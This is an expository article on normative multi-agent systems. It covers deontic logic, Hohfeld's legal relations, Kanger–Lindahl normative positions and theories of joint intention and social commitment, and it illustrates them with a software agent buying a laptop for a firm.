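# Normative multi-agent systems: how norms, commitments and entitlements license what agents do

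## What it means for an agent's action to be licensed

In a normative multi-agent system, norms govern the conduct of a group of software agents, which often work alongside people. The norms determine what each member owes the others, what it may do, and which of its acts can change these obligations and permissions. Researchers have applied the idea to areas such as electronic marketplaces, data licensing, autonomous vehicles and virtual worlds. An agent's action is licensed when the norms in force give the agent standing to perform it. There are several kinds of standing, and much of the theory is about distinguishing them.

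Normative multi-agent systems are usually defined as the intersection of two older fields, normative systems and multi-agent systems, as in *Introduction to Normative Multiagent Systems* (Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen, 2006). Meyer and Wieringa (1993) define a normative system as one "in the behavior of which norms play a role" and which cannot be described or specified without normative concepts. Chopra, van der Torre and colleagues still open with this definition in *Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, their report on a 2015 seminar. Andrighetto, Governatori and colleagues (2013) give two tighter definitions in a volume also called *Normative Multi-Agent Systems*. In the first, agents can decide whether to follow explicitly represented norms, and the system specifies how far agents can change them. The second requires mechanisms for creating, communicating and enforcing norms and for detecting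 violations.

Researchers in this field held their first international symposium at the University of Hertfordshire in April 2005. Its papers are collected in *Proceedings of the Symposium on Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (2005), from AISB, the British learned society for artificial intelligence. Seminars followed in 2007, 2009, 2012 and 2015 at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre. Participants looked for common definitions at the first seminar and planned a handbook at the last.

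### Agents and norms, described from outside

The 2005 symposium borrowed Michael Wooldridge's definition of an agent as a computer system that acts autonomously in some environment to meet its design objectives. "Autonomously" means that the agent controls its own behaviour and internal state. A multi-agent system consists of several such agents that interact.

A norm is a standard of conduct in a group that fixes what its members owe, may do, or can bring about by their acts. It requires a group because, as Andrighetto and colleagues point out, a solitary individual who always behaves the same way has only a habit. Norms are usually conditional, with circumstances that trigger them and an effect that follows. Agents can also break norms, so a norm against walking through a door differs from a wall, which physically blocks the way.

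Designers of multi-agent systems describe an agent by what it owes rather than by what goes on inside it, mostly because they have no choice. In an open marketplace, the buying and selling agents come from different companies, and the marketplace's operator can neither read their code nor set their goals. Alechina, Bassiliades and colleagues (2013) report in *Computational Models for Normative Multi-Agent Systems* that the designers of one framework, OperA, likewise concluded that a society of agents cannot rely on its members to want what the society needs, so its norms must be independent of whoever joins. The operator can still attach consequences to observable conduct, so that a buyer who pays receives the goods and one who does not pay gets no more of them.

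An observer who sees a violation from the outside may be unable to tell whether the agent had any representation of the norm it broke. Andrighetto and colleagues list this among the field's open problems.

### A laptop purchase

Suppose a firm, E, runs a software agent, P, to buy its equipment. E instructs P to buy one laptop this month for a new employee, from any merchant on the online marketplace G, for up to $1,500. A merchant, M, lists a suitable laptop there for $1,200. G's operator has published two rules: whoever confirms an order from an account binds the account's holder to pay within seven days, and a merchant must not block a registered buyer from completing an order for a listed item. P then clicks "confirm" to order the laptop from M.

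E's instruction is a norm, and a fairly complete one by the standard of the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright. In *The Analysis of Norms*, a chapter of *Norm and Action* (1963), he identified six components in every prescription. Here the authority is E, the subject is P, the content is buying a laptop, the occasion is this month, and the condition of application is that somebody has a suitable laptop for sale. The sixth component, the character, is "ought" for buying some laptop and "may" for buying M's in particular.

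Five separate facts lie behind the click. P is able to pay, since it holds working card details. Nothing forbids P to pay. E has expressly permitted it. M may not obstruct it. And the click binds E to a contract, because under G's rules P has an institutional power, a capacity to change normative relations by performing a recognised act. After the click E has a social commitment to M: E, the debtor, owes M, the creditor, that $1,200 will arrive within the week. (Whether a court would uphold G's first rule is a matter of contract law. In this example the rule simply holds.)

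These facts usually occur together, which is why people treat them as one. Each row of the table after the first changes one detail of the story.

| Change to the story | P is able to pay | Nothing forbids it | E has expressly permitted it | M may not obstruct it | The click binds E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| The card has expired | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
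| E gave P the card and account but no word about laptops | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| E told P to spend no more than $1,000 | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
| G lets merchants turn automated buyers away | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| G treats a software agent's order as an enquiry until a person signs | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |

In the expired card case, E owes M money that P has no means of sending. In the $1,000 limit case, P does something E has forbidden. E may cut off P's access afterwards, but E is still bound by its contract with M.

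Andrighetto and colleagues use the example of a priest to make the same distinction. His church forbids him to marry a couple of mixed religion unless both promise to raise their children in the faith. If he marries them without the promise, the marriage is valid but the church may discipline him, so he had the power to marry them but not the permission. Power also differs from ability, since a priest too ill to stand keeps his power to marry people but is physically unable to do it, while a layman who knows the ceremony by heart is able to perform it but has no power to marry anyone.

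The $1,000 limit changes two answers to "no" because an authority cannot permit and forbid the same act at the same time. But two authorities can disagree. If E permits the purchase and G's operator bans automated buyers, P has E's express permission but still breaks one of G's norms. The answer to "Is P allowed to do this?" therefore depends on whose norms are meant.

### Obligation, permission and prohibition

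The formal study of these notions is deontic logic, which von Wright founded in 1951. He modelled it on the logic of necessity and possibility. Take "it is obligatory that a" as basic and write it O a. The other two notions follow, with Perm for permission so that the letter P can stay with the buying agent:

- a is forbidden when its absence is obligatory: F a = O ¬a.
- a is permitted when its absence is not obligatory: Perm a = ¬O ¬a.

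So a is permitted exactly when it is not forbidden. The standard systems also include the principle that whatever is obligatory is permitted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* lists two further statuses in the traditional scheme. An act is omissible when it is not obligatory, and optional when it is neither obligatory nor forbidden. For P, buying a laptop is obligatory, but buying M's laptop is optional as long as another merchant has a suitable one.

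Obligation is analogous to necessity, except that what is obligatory may not happen. Whatever is necessary is true, but a does not follow from O a (a is obligatory). The whole subject depends on this difference. Meyer and Wieringa complained that specifications of computer systems had ignored it by ruling out illegal behaviour, which left no way to state what should follow when such behaviour occurred anyway.

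### Weak and strong permission

The formula Perm a = ¬O ¬a defines permission as the absence of prohibition. Von Wright once accepted this view but came to think it a serious error. He argued that nobody can list all possible acts, because new ones appear as skills and institutions develop, and that every authority leaves many acts unconsidered. He therefore distinguished weak from strong permission. An act is weakly permitted if the authority has not forbidden it. It is strongly permitted if the authority has also subjected it to a norm, roughly by considering the act and deciding to allow it. When E hands over the card without mentioning laptops, P has only weak permission to buy one.

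The difference has practical effects. A strong permission can make an exception to a general ban. Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2012), in *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic*, take the case of Australia's consumer credit act of 2009, which bars people from credit activity unless they hold a licence. They write it as two rules:

- r₁: ⇒O ¬CreditActivity
- r₂: CreditLicence ⇒P CreditActivity

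The arrow ⇒O yields an obligation and ⇒P a permission, unless a contrary rule defeats it. Without a licence, only r₁ applies and the activity is forbidden, but a licence triggers r₂, the stronger rule, which overrides r₁ and permits the activity. The notation can also express that an order normally obliges the buyer to pay, but not if the vendor already owes the buyer the same amount. An express permission can also block later prohibitions, whereas a weak permission lasts only until somebody issues a ban.

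Weak permission can result from an unresolved conflict between rules. Governatori and colleagues imagine a park where one rule prohibits vehicles from entering, another requires them to enter in an emergency, and neither rule takes priority. For a vehicle in an emergency, their cautious logic derives neither the prohibition nor the obligation. Entering and staying out are then both weakly permitted, although nobody explicitly permitted either.

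An authority can settle the status of every act it has not considered by adopting a closing rule. The rule "whatever is not forbidden is permitted" works. The converse, "whatever is not permitted is forbidden", fails because neither doing an unconsidered act nor refraining from it has permission, so both would be forbidden, which von Wright regards as a contradiction. The converse can be repaired by restricting it to doing, so that any act whose performance lacks permission is forbidden but refraining is always allowed. A firm that bars its buying agents from every purchase it has not approved uses the repaired version. Under such a policy, E's silence about laptops would amount to a prohibition, and the third row of the table would have a "no" under "nothing forbids it" as well.

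Explicit permissions also cause trouble for some ordinary rules of logic. Since a implies a or b, a permission to buy a laptop seems to yield a permission to buy a laptop or a yacht. But anyone told "you may buy a laptop or a yacht" thinks they may buy either. Together, these two steps let one small permission license everything. *Is Free Choice Permission Admissible in Classical Deontic Logic?* (2019) gives a reason to reject the first step for strong permission, namely that the system may contain an explicit norm that grants a and nothing else. More recently, *Permissive and regulative norms in deontic logic* (Olszewski, Parent and van der Torre, 2024) extends an earlier account of both kinds of permission to a family of input/output logics, which treat norms as rules that turn conditions into obligations.

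On von Wright's analysis, when E grants a permission, it at least declares that it will tolerate the act. He thought this declaration could be a promise not to interfere, which places E under an obligation, or only an announcement of E's intentions, which may not be a norm at all. Either way, E's toleration does not restrain M. To restrain M, someone must also prohibit it from hindering P, and von Wright calls this combination of permission and prohibition a "right". A command to M to make the purchase possible, for example by keeping stock in reserve, would be stronger still. He calls that a "claim", but the word is used more broadly here, for anything one party can demand of another who has the matching duty.

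### Regimentation and sanctions

Designers can make norms effective in two ways. Regimentation means building the system so that no agent can perform the forbidden action. Enforcement leaves the action possible but responds to it with a sanction, such as a penalty. Public transport is the stock example. Ticket gates at a metro station regiment the rule against travelling without a ticket, while occasional inspectors on a train with open doors enforce it. Alechina and colleagues describe ISLANDER, a tool for specifying electronic institutions, as a fully regimented example in which agents can never violate the norms.

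E could regiment its $1,000 limit by having the card issuer decline any larger charge, so that P could not overspend. Or E could read the statement each month and withdraw the card from any agent that has broken the limit.

Regimentation suits prohibitions far better than obligations. A barrier can stop an act, but ensuring an act means forcing the agent to perform it, which is rarely possible with an autonomous agent. G's operator could come close by taking the money before it accepts any order, but that would replace the duty to pay within seven days with a different arrangement. Andrighetto and colleagues add that even the metro gate only makes violation difficult, since a determined passenger can break it. They argue that the concept of a norm would make little sense if violation were impossible in every conceivable way.

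Sanctions can fail because inspectors miss violations, and agents may find ways to block the penalty. A fine can even increase violations by removing people's moral reason for complying. An obligation is also not the same thing as the threat of a penalty, although Alan Anderson's early definition came close to equating them. He proposed that p is obligatory if its falsity entails a sanction S, in symbols O p = □(¬p → S), where □ means "necessarily". Critics replied that many violations go unpunished. Anderson answered that S meant only that something bad, or a violation, had occurred. This avoids the objection but leaves S with little connection to sanctions.

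It can also be hard to tell a sanction from a permitted alternative. Governatori and colleagues consider an invoice that requires payment within seven days, failing that 5% interest, and failing that 10%. A customer who ends up paying the 10% has committed two violations if the contract is written as three separate rules. If it is written as one rule with an ordered chain of fallbacks, the same customer has complied, though to a lower degree than one who paid on time. They think the chained version matches the law.

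### Two senses of "entitlement"

In law, an entitlement is a party's normative standing, which may be a claim on another's conduct, a liberty to act, a power to change normative relations, or an immunity against having others change one's own. The jurist Wesley Hohfeld drew these distinctions in 1913. Governatori and colleagues use "entitlement" for one common pattern, in which a permission for one party generates an obligation for another. Their example is the American copyright owner, who may choose statutory damages, normally between $750 and $30,000 for each work, in place of actual losses. Once the owner chooses statutory damages, the infringer has to pay them.

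In conversation, an entitlement is a recognised right to assert something. P is entitled to tell E that M's laptop has 16 gigabytes of memory if P can point to M's specification sheet when E asks how P knows. This use of the term comes from the philosopher Robert Brandom, whose work Rodger Kibble applied to agent communication in a paper in the AISB proceedings.

An agent can have one kind of entitlement without the other. P is entitled to report the size of the memory before anyone has bought anything. After the click, E has a legal claim to delivery, but if M has given no date, P is not entitled to tell E that the laptop will arrive on Tuesday.

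## Hohfeld's legal relations and the logic of rights, from 1913

In ordinary speech, every legal entitlement in the laptop case is called a "right". P has a right to place the order, and a right to commit E's money by doing so. M has a right to its $1,200. E has a right not to have the price raised afterwards. Hohfeld thought this loose usage led even good judges to make bad arguments. In *Some Fundamental Legal Conceptions as Applied in Judicial Reasoning* (1913), he separated four relations that were all called "rights" and named the other party's position in each.

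One of Hohfeld's examples comes from Quinn v. Leathem, which the House of Lords decided in 1901. Lord Lindley said that the plaintiff was at liberty to deal with anyone willing to deal with him. He called this liberty a right and concluded that everyone else had a general duty not to prevent the plaintiff from exercising it. Hohfeld replied that no such duty follows. The owners of a shrimp salad can tell a man that he may eat it if he can, without agreeing to keep out of his way. He wrongs nobody by eating it, but an owner who holds on to the dish so that he can't eat it doesn't wrong him either. A court may have good policy reasons to add a duty of non-interference, but it can't justify that duty just by calling the liberty a right.

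### Eight positions in two groups

Hohfeld arranged eight legal positions in two groups of four. The first group (claim, duty, liberty and no-claim) concerns what parties owe each other, and the second (power, liability, immunity and disability) concerns who can change what they owe. Hohfeld himself called a claim a "right", a liberty a "privilege" and a no-claim a "no-right". Each row of the table lists a position, the matching position of the other party, and the position the holder would have without the first.

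| Position | Correlative, held by the other party | Opposite, for the same party | In the laptop case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Duty | No-claim | After the click, M can demand $1,200 of E, and E has a duty to pay it. |
| Liberty | No-claim | Duty | E has permitted the purchase, so P owes E no duty to refrain and E has no claim that it refrain. |
| Power | Liability | Disability | By clicking "confirm", P can make E a debtor, and E is exposed to that change. |
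| Immunity | Disability | Liability | Suppose no rule of G lets a merchant reprice a confirmed order. If M announces a new price of $1,300, E still owes $1,200. |

Correlatives describe the same relation from each party's side, so M has a claim to payment only if E has a duty to pay. Exactly one of two opposites holds on a given matter, so E has either an immunity against M or a liability to M.

Liberty and duty need more care, because the duty that a liberty excludes has the reverse content. A man who contracts to walk onto his own land has a duty to enter and also a liberty to enter. What he cannot have, if he has the liberty, is a duty to stay off. The same goes for P if E orders it to buy a laptop. In a semi-formal notation that Sergot, in *Normative Positions*, adapts from the legal theorist Lars Lindahl, where x and y are the parties:

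- Claim(x, y, q) ↔ Duty(y, x, q)
- Liberty(x, y, q) ↔ ¬Duty(x, y, not-q)

The second formula has a "not" inside it that the first lacks, so the scheme is less symmetrical than Hohfeld's diagram of it. *A discrete-time temporal deontic STIT logic based on interpreted systems* (2025) still calls the asymmetry "strange".

Every position holds between two particular parties. If the owner of a salad contracts with Y never to eat it, he no longer has a liberty towards Y to eat it, but he still has one towards everyone else. If E's $1,000 limit rules out M's laptop, P has no liberty towards E to buy the laptop, but P breaks no duty to M by buying it. *Understanding Privacy by Formalizing It* (2026), which uses Hohfeld's scheme to analyse privacy rights, therefore describes a liberty as a directed version of weak permission.

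For Hohfeld, a person has a legal power when they control the facts that change a legal relation. If A posts B a letter offering to sell land for $10,000, B has the power to bind them both by posting an acceptance. Hohfeld valued that power at about $5,000 if the land was worth $15,000. He treated agency in the same way, with the principal granting powers to the agent and taking on matching liabilities. On his account, an innkeeper has a liability rather than a standing duty to every traveller, and a traveller creates the duty by asking for a room and offering the money.

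As with P's overspending, having a power does not imply a liberty to use it. A landowner who promises Y not to sell to Z can still transfer the land to Z, but doing so breaks his duty to Y.

### Listing every possible position

Hohfeld thought his relations too basic to define, and explained them by their opposites, correlatives and examples. The Swedish philosopher Stig Kanger wanted something exact enough to reason with. He combined two operators. One is the obligation operator O of deontic logic, with Perm defined from it as before. The other is an action operator: Eₐ q means that agent a brings it about that q, where q is some state of affairs. (The operator always has a subscript here, which distinguishes it from the firm E.)

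The logic needs few rules. Logically equivalent formulas can replace each other, and three principles do the rest:

- What an agent brings about is the case: Eₐ q → q.
- Obligations combine and separate: O(p ∧ q) ↔ (O p ∧ O q).
- Nothing impossible is obligatory: ¬O(q ∧ ¬q).

Eₐ q does not specify how agent a brought about q or whether it did so intentionally, which suits agents that an observer can judge only by their behaviour.

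Let q stand for "M's laptop is on order for E". Then Perm Eₚ q means that P may order it, and ¬Perm Eₘ ¬q means that M is not permitted to see to it that there is no order. Together they come close to von Wright's "right", a permission plus a ban on hindering. Sergot discusses the same pair for a man who wants to put up a fence, and calls it only an approximation because it does not cover a neighbour who tries to interfere and fails.

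Kanger worked out every consistent combination of such formulas. Lindahl refined the method in 1977, and his version is the easier one to derive. With respect to q, an agent a does exactly one of three things:

1. It brings q about: Eₐ q.
2. It brings about the contrary: Eₐ ¬q.
3. It stays passive: ¬Eₐ q ∧ ¬Eₐ ¬q.

It cannot do both the first and the second, because q and ¬q would then both be true. The norms can permit or not permit each of the three, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations.

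One of the eight combinations permits nothing, so the agent is obliged not to bring q about, not to bring ¬q about, and not to stay passive. These obligations combine into a single obligation to do none of the three. The agent always does one of them, so it cannot meet that obligation. Nothing impossible is obligatory, so this combination is ruled out. That leaves seven positions, listed here in Lindahl's order.

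| Position | P may order the laptop | P may see to it that there is no order | P may stay passive | E's instruction to P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | Order it, cancel it or leave it alone |
| 2 | yes | no | yes | Order it if you like, but never cancel |
| 3 | yes | yes | no | Order it or cancel it, but settle the matter |
| 4 | no | yes | yes | Cancel if you like, but never order |
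| 5 | yes | no | no | Order it |
| 6 | no | no | yes | Stay out of it |
| 7 | no | yes | no | Make sure there is no order |
| None | no | no | no | No consistent instruction |

Kanger distinguished only six positions for one agent, because his formulas did not separate position 1 from position 3. Sergot illustrates the difference with a judge, who may send a prisoner to jail or see to it that he stays out, but must do one or the other.

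For two agents, Kanger's six positions make 36 pairs, of which 26 are consistent. Lindahl's seven make 49 pairs, of which 35 are consistent. A pair is inconsistent if, for example, P must order the laptop and M must see to it that there is no order.

Pairs of this kind still cannot express a joint duty. Suppose E has two buying agents and requires that one or the other order the laptop, without requiring it of either. To express such duties, Lindahl considered what two agents do together. Each agent can bring about q, bring about ¬q, or do neither, which gives nine combinations. Two of these are impossible because one agent brings about q while the other brings about ¬q. Each of the remaining seven may be permitted or not, and at least one must be, so there are 2⁷ − 1 = 127 joint positions.

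Sergot split passivity in two, according to whether q holds anyway. E might let P order the laptop, cancel it or do nothing, but require that any order be P's own. Lindahl's seven positions cannot express that condition. With four options instead of three, one agent has 2⁴ − 1 = 15 positions. For two agents, q either holds or does not, and in each case each agent either has or has not brought this about, which gives eight possibilities and 2⁸ − 1 = 255 positions.

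Sorting through 255 formulas by hand is tedious. In this logic, a position is a choice of which options to permit, with at least one permitted, so a program can generate the list without a theorem prover. Sergot published such a program in 2001, for any number of agents and states of affairs. Users answer a series of questions meant to help them find the right position in a practical case. Suppose a library borrower has to return a book. To find a second person's position, the user decides whether that person may return it and, if so, whether they may also leave it unreturned. The answers show whether the second person must return the book, may do either, or must not return it.

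Sergot defends this much detail on practical grounds. A rule about who may put a car in a car park has the same form as a rule about which program may add an entry to a file, and whoever builds the access control system has to settle every case.

### Duties that arise from a violation

Kanger and Lindahl relied on what is in effect standard deontic logic, which breaks down over duties that arise when somebody violates another duty. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm published the best-known example of these contrary-to-duty paradoxes in 1963. A version for the laptop case goes as follows, where d means that M delivers and c means that M sends E a cancellation notice:

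1. M ought to deliver: O d.
2. It ought to be that, if M delivers, it sends no cancellation notice: O(d → ¬c).
3. If M does not deliver, it ought to send one: ¬d → O c.
4. M does not deliver: ¬d.

In English the four statements are consistent, and none of them follows from the others. In the logic, lines 1 and 2 together oblige M to deliver and send no notice, which gives O ¬c. Lines 3 and 4 give O c. M is therefore obliged to send the notice and also obliged not to send it, which the logic rules out.

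Rewriting line 3 in the style of line 2, as O(¬d → c), removes the contradiction, but the line then adds nothing because it follows from line 1 alone. So does the obligation that, if M does not deliver, it burns down its warehouse. Rewriting line 2 in the style of line 3, as d → O ¬c, also leaves a line that adds nothing. It follows from the fact that M has not delivered, since any conditional with a false "if" part counts as true.

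A common repair introduces a conditional obligation, O(c | ¬d), for what ought to be the case given that M does not deliver. It is interpreted using a ranking of situations in which delivery without a notice is best, and non-delivery with a notice is better than non-delivery without one. Line 3 then describes the best situation without delivery, and does not contradict line 1. However, the conditional obligation no longer automatically yields a plain duty to send the notice once M has failed to deliver, and logicians disagree about when it should. The ordered chain of fallbacks that Governatori and colleagues used for late invoices is another way to keep the first duty and its substitute in one rule.

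Sergot concedes that standard deontic logic has these faults but considers them "relatively benign" for listing positions. The list concerns what the norms permit at one moment about one state of affairs, and it contains no conditional duties. His general method also works with other logics, though the number of positions can change. This is a fair defence of the list, but it does not help a marketplace designer, who needs rules for what a merchant owes after a missed delivery.

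### To whom a duty is owed

Kanger's formula for M's duty to deliver, O Eₘ d, leaves out E, the other party, although Hohfeld's duties always run from one party to another. Markovich (2019) recounts in *Understanding Hohfeld and Formalizing Legal Rights* that the logician David Makinson pointed this out, and that Henning Herrestad and Christen Krogh named the problem a "loss of direction". Because of it, a formula meant to describe the relation between two agents may join two obligations that they owe to other people.

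The loss can also produce false conclusions. Suppose E orders P to buy this particular laptop, so that P ought to see to it that q (O Eₚ q). Whatever P brings about is the case, so O q follows. But if q ought to be the case, M may not see to it that ¬q. E's order to P therefore binds M, who was not a party to it. If G lets merchants turn automated buyers away, M is permitted to refuse the sale, and the correct description of the situation is a contradiction in Kanger's logic.

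Herrestad and Krogh gave the obligation operator two indices, one for the bearer of the duty and one for the counterparty. In a simplified notation, O[P→E] Eₚ q means that P owes it to E to order the laptop. It does not cover M's duties. They built the directed obligation from two simpler ones, one indexed to the bearer and one to the counterparty, instead of taking it as basic, because they wanted to keep an undirected obligation for cases where it is unclear whether there is a counterparty.

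The indices leave open how to identify the counterparty. Herrestad and Krogh favoured the party who benefits from the duty, while Makinson looked for the party who can take legal action if the duty goes unfulfilled. The two tests can give different answers for M's duty to deliver, because the new employee will use the laptop but E is the one who can complain. Munindar Singh, who based his account of agents on directed commitments, later defined Hohfeld's relations in terms of those commitments.

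### Permission and power

The combinations of O and Eₐ describe only Hohfeld's first group. Kanger called one of his simple types "power", but it was a kind of permission, and Sergot calls some of Kanger's names unfortunate for this reason.

A real power cannot be defined as a permission to change what somebody owes, because when P overspends, P has the power without the permission. Such a definition would have let a single logic cover both groups. Markovich reports that Makinson described the difference by its consequences. Someone who acts without permission can expect a sanction, while someone who attempts a legal act without the power to perform it does not perform it.

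Hohfeld's own explanation of legal power has the opposite fault of covering too much. He observed that a man who assaults another gives his victim a liberty of self-defence. Since the attacker controls the facts that create this liberty, he seems to have a legal power to create it. Lindahl and Reidhav (2017), in *Legal Power*, exclude such cases by requiring that the legal effect depend on the person's manifesting an intention to achieve it. A punch doesn't meet this condition, unlike B's letter of acceptance. Their analysis covers only physical persons, so it leaves open whose intention P's click manifests.

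Sergot accepts the whole objection. He regards the theory of normative positions as one component of a theory of rights, to which others must add power, time and a richer account of action. He and Andrew Jones had published a separate formal account of power in 1996. Designers of practical languages have also kept power distinct from permission, prohibition and obligation. eFLINT, a language for writing norms that software can process, represents all four, as *Reflections on the design, applications and implementations of the normative specification language* (2025) explains.

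### Two attempts to rebuild the scheme

Markovich gives all eight positions a direction, even those that seem to need none. For example, an American state has the power to summon only certain people as jurors, and Markovich, who is Hungarian, is not one of them. She treats a right against everybody, such as an owner's claim that people keep off the land, as a large collection of separate claims against individuals. She treats a civil liberty such as free speech as a claim against each other person that they not stop the speaker. On this view, Hohfeld was right to treat bare liberty as basic, since claims can supply the protection.

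She then describes a duty by what follows if the bearer does not fulfil it. Makinson's test had been that x owes y a duty if, in case of failure, y has the power to start legal action. Taken literally, the test is too generous. If x happens to do the thing, the "if" part is false and the conditional true, so anybody who delivered a laptop would count as having owed it. Sergot added that people can start legal actions over duties that never existed, and lose. Markovich's version is:

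O[x→y] Eₓ q ↔ □(¬Eₓ q → Claim[y] Eⱼ Eₓ comp(q))

Here j is the judiciary, comp(q) means that the failure of q has been made good, and □ means "necessarily, under this legal system". So E owes M the $1,200 exactly when, necessarily, if E does not pay, M has a claim that the court make E compensate M. The □ deals with the accidental delivery, and the claim replaces the power to sue. Using a claim also covers small children, who have rights but cannot take legal steps themselves to enforce them, and cases that public authorities bring on their own initiative.

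The claim against the court is also a claim, so the formula applies to it too and could repeat forever. Markovich suggests either not letting x stand for the court in the formula or following the chain of appeals until it ends at the highest court.

If x has a power over y, then when x makes the relevant legal statement, y's position necessarily changes, because the statement creates or ends a duty or a power. Without the power, the statement has no effect. For example, if Markovich signs a paper before witnesses that purports to transfer Trump Tower to the reader, the building's ownership does not change.

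She acknowledges that this account has no formal definition of compensation, and that its formula for power admits trivial cases that do not capture how exercising a power triggers a change. She also keeps standard deontic logic and sets its usual problems aside. She relies on courts deliberately, because she regards enforcement by the state as the mark of a legal right. To apply the scheme to debt claims no court would hear, a marketplace would have to replace j with its own dispute procedure.

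Hohfeld's two squares resemble the traditional square of opposition, which relates what is necessary, impossible, possible and possibly not the case. The resemblance is imperfect because the relation between liberty and duty contains an extra "not". Matteo Pascucci and Giovanni Sileno (2021) extend the squares to hexagons by adding two notions, contingency and absoluteness. Applied to duties, contingency means having no duty to act and no duty to refrain, while absoluteness means having a duty either to act or to refrain. Each is the plain negation of the other, as with claim and no-claim, and this restores the symmetry that Hohfeld drew.

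Their longer treatment, *A formal, diagrammatic, and operational study of normative relations* (2023), deals mainly with the second group. It takes ability as basic and uses it to define three kinds of power, centred on the outcome, the change and the force involved. It builds diagrams of opposition for them and implements the framework in answer set programming, a technique in which a computer finds the sets of conclusions consistent with a list of rules.

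Starting from ability is risky, because a priest who is too ill to stand still has the power to marry people. "Ability" must therefore include what the norms make possible for an agent, regardless of what its body or software can do at the time. *Allowed, or enabled, that is the question* takes this view and compares a normative system to someone who gives others abilities so that they will carry out certain directives. In this account, G enables P to bind E because trade on the marketplace depends on binding orders, and E decides which orders P is allowed to place.

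## Commitment as a relation between agents, 1990 to 1998

When P clicks "confirm", E owes M $1,200, whatever P or E was thinking at the time. Artificial intelligence researchers originally used the word "commitment" to mean an agent's persistence in its own beliefs or plans, rather than a relation like this. In *Commitments in multiagent systems*, a later retrospective, Singh recalls that planning research in the 1970s favoured "least commitment", meaning keeping as many options open for as long as possible. An agent can drop a commitment of this kind without wronging anyone, because nobody else is party to it.

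### Teamwork from mutual belief

When research on groups of agents began in earnest in the 1980s, the natural step was to build teamwork out of the mental states of the members. Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990), in *On Acting Together*, did this formally. They began with a single agent, which has a persistent goal p if it:

- believes that p is not yet true,
- wants p to become true, and
- goes on wanting this until it believes that p is true, that p never will be, or that its reason for wanting p has gone.

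Matching goals are not enough to make two agents a team. Suppose driver A is leading driver B until B knows the way home. Each intends to do his part as long as the other does, and both know this. If A realises that he does not know where B lives, he gives up the goal as impossible, and nothing in the arrangement stops him from speeding away. The convoy is fragile even if this never happens, because each driver knows it could. If B pulls over with engine trouble, A may conclude that B now knows the way and drive on.

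Levesque and colleagues looked for the missing bond in mutual belief. A and B mutually believe p if each believes p, each believes that the other believes it, and so on without end:

Bel(A, p), Bel(B, p), Bel(A, Bel(B, p)), Bel(B, Bel(A, p)), Bel(A, Bel(B, Bel(A, p))), …

Treating the pair as one agent, and replacing its beliefs with mutual beliefs, does not quite work. If A privately discovers that p is impossible, he has to drop the goal at once, although the definition requires the pair to keep it until both mutually believe that it is impossible. The final definition therefore uses a weaker kind of goal. An agent has p as a weak goal if it still wants p, or if it has found out that p is true or impossible and wants to make that mutually believed. Two agents then have a joint persistent goal if:

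1. they mutually believe that p is not yet true,
2. they mutually believe that both want it to become true, and
3. they go on mutually believing that each has p as a weak goal, until they mutually believe that p is true, that it never will be, or that the reason for it has gone.

A joint intention is a joint persistent goal to have done something together, with both agents mutually believing throughout that they were doing it.

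The definition implies that each member has p as a persistent goal of its own. It also implies that a member who privately finds out that p is true or impossible acquires a new persistent goal of letting the other know. So B must signal when he recognises his street. Levesque and colleagues use the same result to explain why contracts normally specify concrete deliverables, since a party has to be able to show that it has done its part.

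### Why messages fail to produce mutual belief

Suppose the drivers can communicate only by text message, and messages sometimes get lost. B writes, "I know my way now." If the message arrives, A knows this, but B does not know that A knows. A replies, "OK." If the reply arrives, B knows that A knows, but A cannot tell whether it arrived. Each further reply that arrives adds one level of belief, but its sender cannot tell whether it arrived. Mutual belief requires infinitely many levels, so no finite exchange produces it.

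Levesque and colleagues avoided the problem by assuming that agents can always reach the correct mutual belief. Singh, in *The Intentions of Teams* (1998), objected that this is impossible whenever messages are unreliable or can take arbitrarily long. Agents in such a network have only the mutual beliefs they started with. Computer scientists had used mutual belief mainly to prove that certain problems have no solution, and Singh found it puzzling that theories meant for real environments relied on it.

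The assumption is more reasonable for people talking face to face, and Levesque and colleagues wanted to explain why conversation is full of "uh-huh" and "OK". Singh grants that live speech is different, but he objects that programmers then assumed one unacknowledged message between machines would have the same effect, as if all the agents shared a single store of beliefs.

Mutual belief is also easy to destroy. Levesque and colleagues accept that suspicion at any level defeats a joint commitment, including one party's belief that the other thinks it is suspicious. They apply this to international treaties, which they expect to fail in difficult situations if the parties distrust each other. They may well be right about when treaties fail, but a state that distrusts the other parties is still bound by the treaty. Similarly, E still owes M $1,200 if M starts to doubt that E will pay. The theory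 is better at explaining what keeps a team working together than what its members owe.

### Psychological and social commitment

Singh (1991), in *Social and psychological commitments in multiagent systems*, argued that researchers were using "commitment" for two related things that should not be conflated. A psychological commitment is internal to an agent, like its persistence in a plan, while a social commitment is external and holds between agents.

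An agent can have a social commitment without having the goal of fulfilling it. An airline that sells 120 tickets for a plane with 100 seats has a social commitment to every ticket holder, but it cannot have the goal of boarding them all. If 20 people fail to turn up, it has broken no commitment. If more than 100 arrive, it compensates those left behind, and overselling is still profitable on average.

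Singh recalls reaching the distinction by thinking about standard procedures in organisations. A paramedic nurse who gives a collapsed patient the specified dose of the right drug has acted correctly even if the patient dies. This suggested to him that a member could have a commitment to the organisation itself, and that the member's conduct was what mattered.

The creditor of a social commitment need not benefit from it. A shipper may commit to a merchant to deliver a parcel to a customer, just as a constable may commit to a district attorney to arrest a citizen. Singh therefore left the question of who benefits out of the definition, unlike Herrestad and Krogh, who looked for the beneficiary of a duty to find its counterparty. He also gave each commitment a context, the group or organisation whose norms give it force and which settles disputes about it. For E's debt to M, the context is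 the marketplace G. (His formal definition, with the context as one of its four places, belongs to his later work on rights.)

Commitments can hold a team together without mutual belief, because each member can commit to the team without knowing who the other members are. Singh defined a team by its members, their commitments and the rules that coordinate their actions. Seen from outside, the team intends whatever comes about in every course of events that fits those commitments and rules and the members' intentions. If one member intends p and another intends that q hold if p does, the team can intend q although neither member does. Joint intention is stricter, because it requires the members to be committed, both to the team and to each other, to bringing about what they intend. Even if every player in a football team intends to win, the team has no joint intention to win without those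 commitments.

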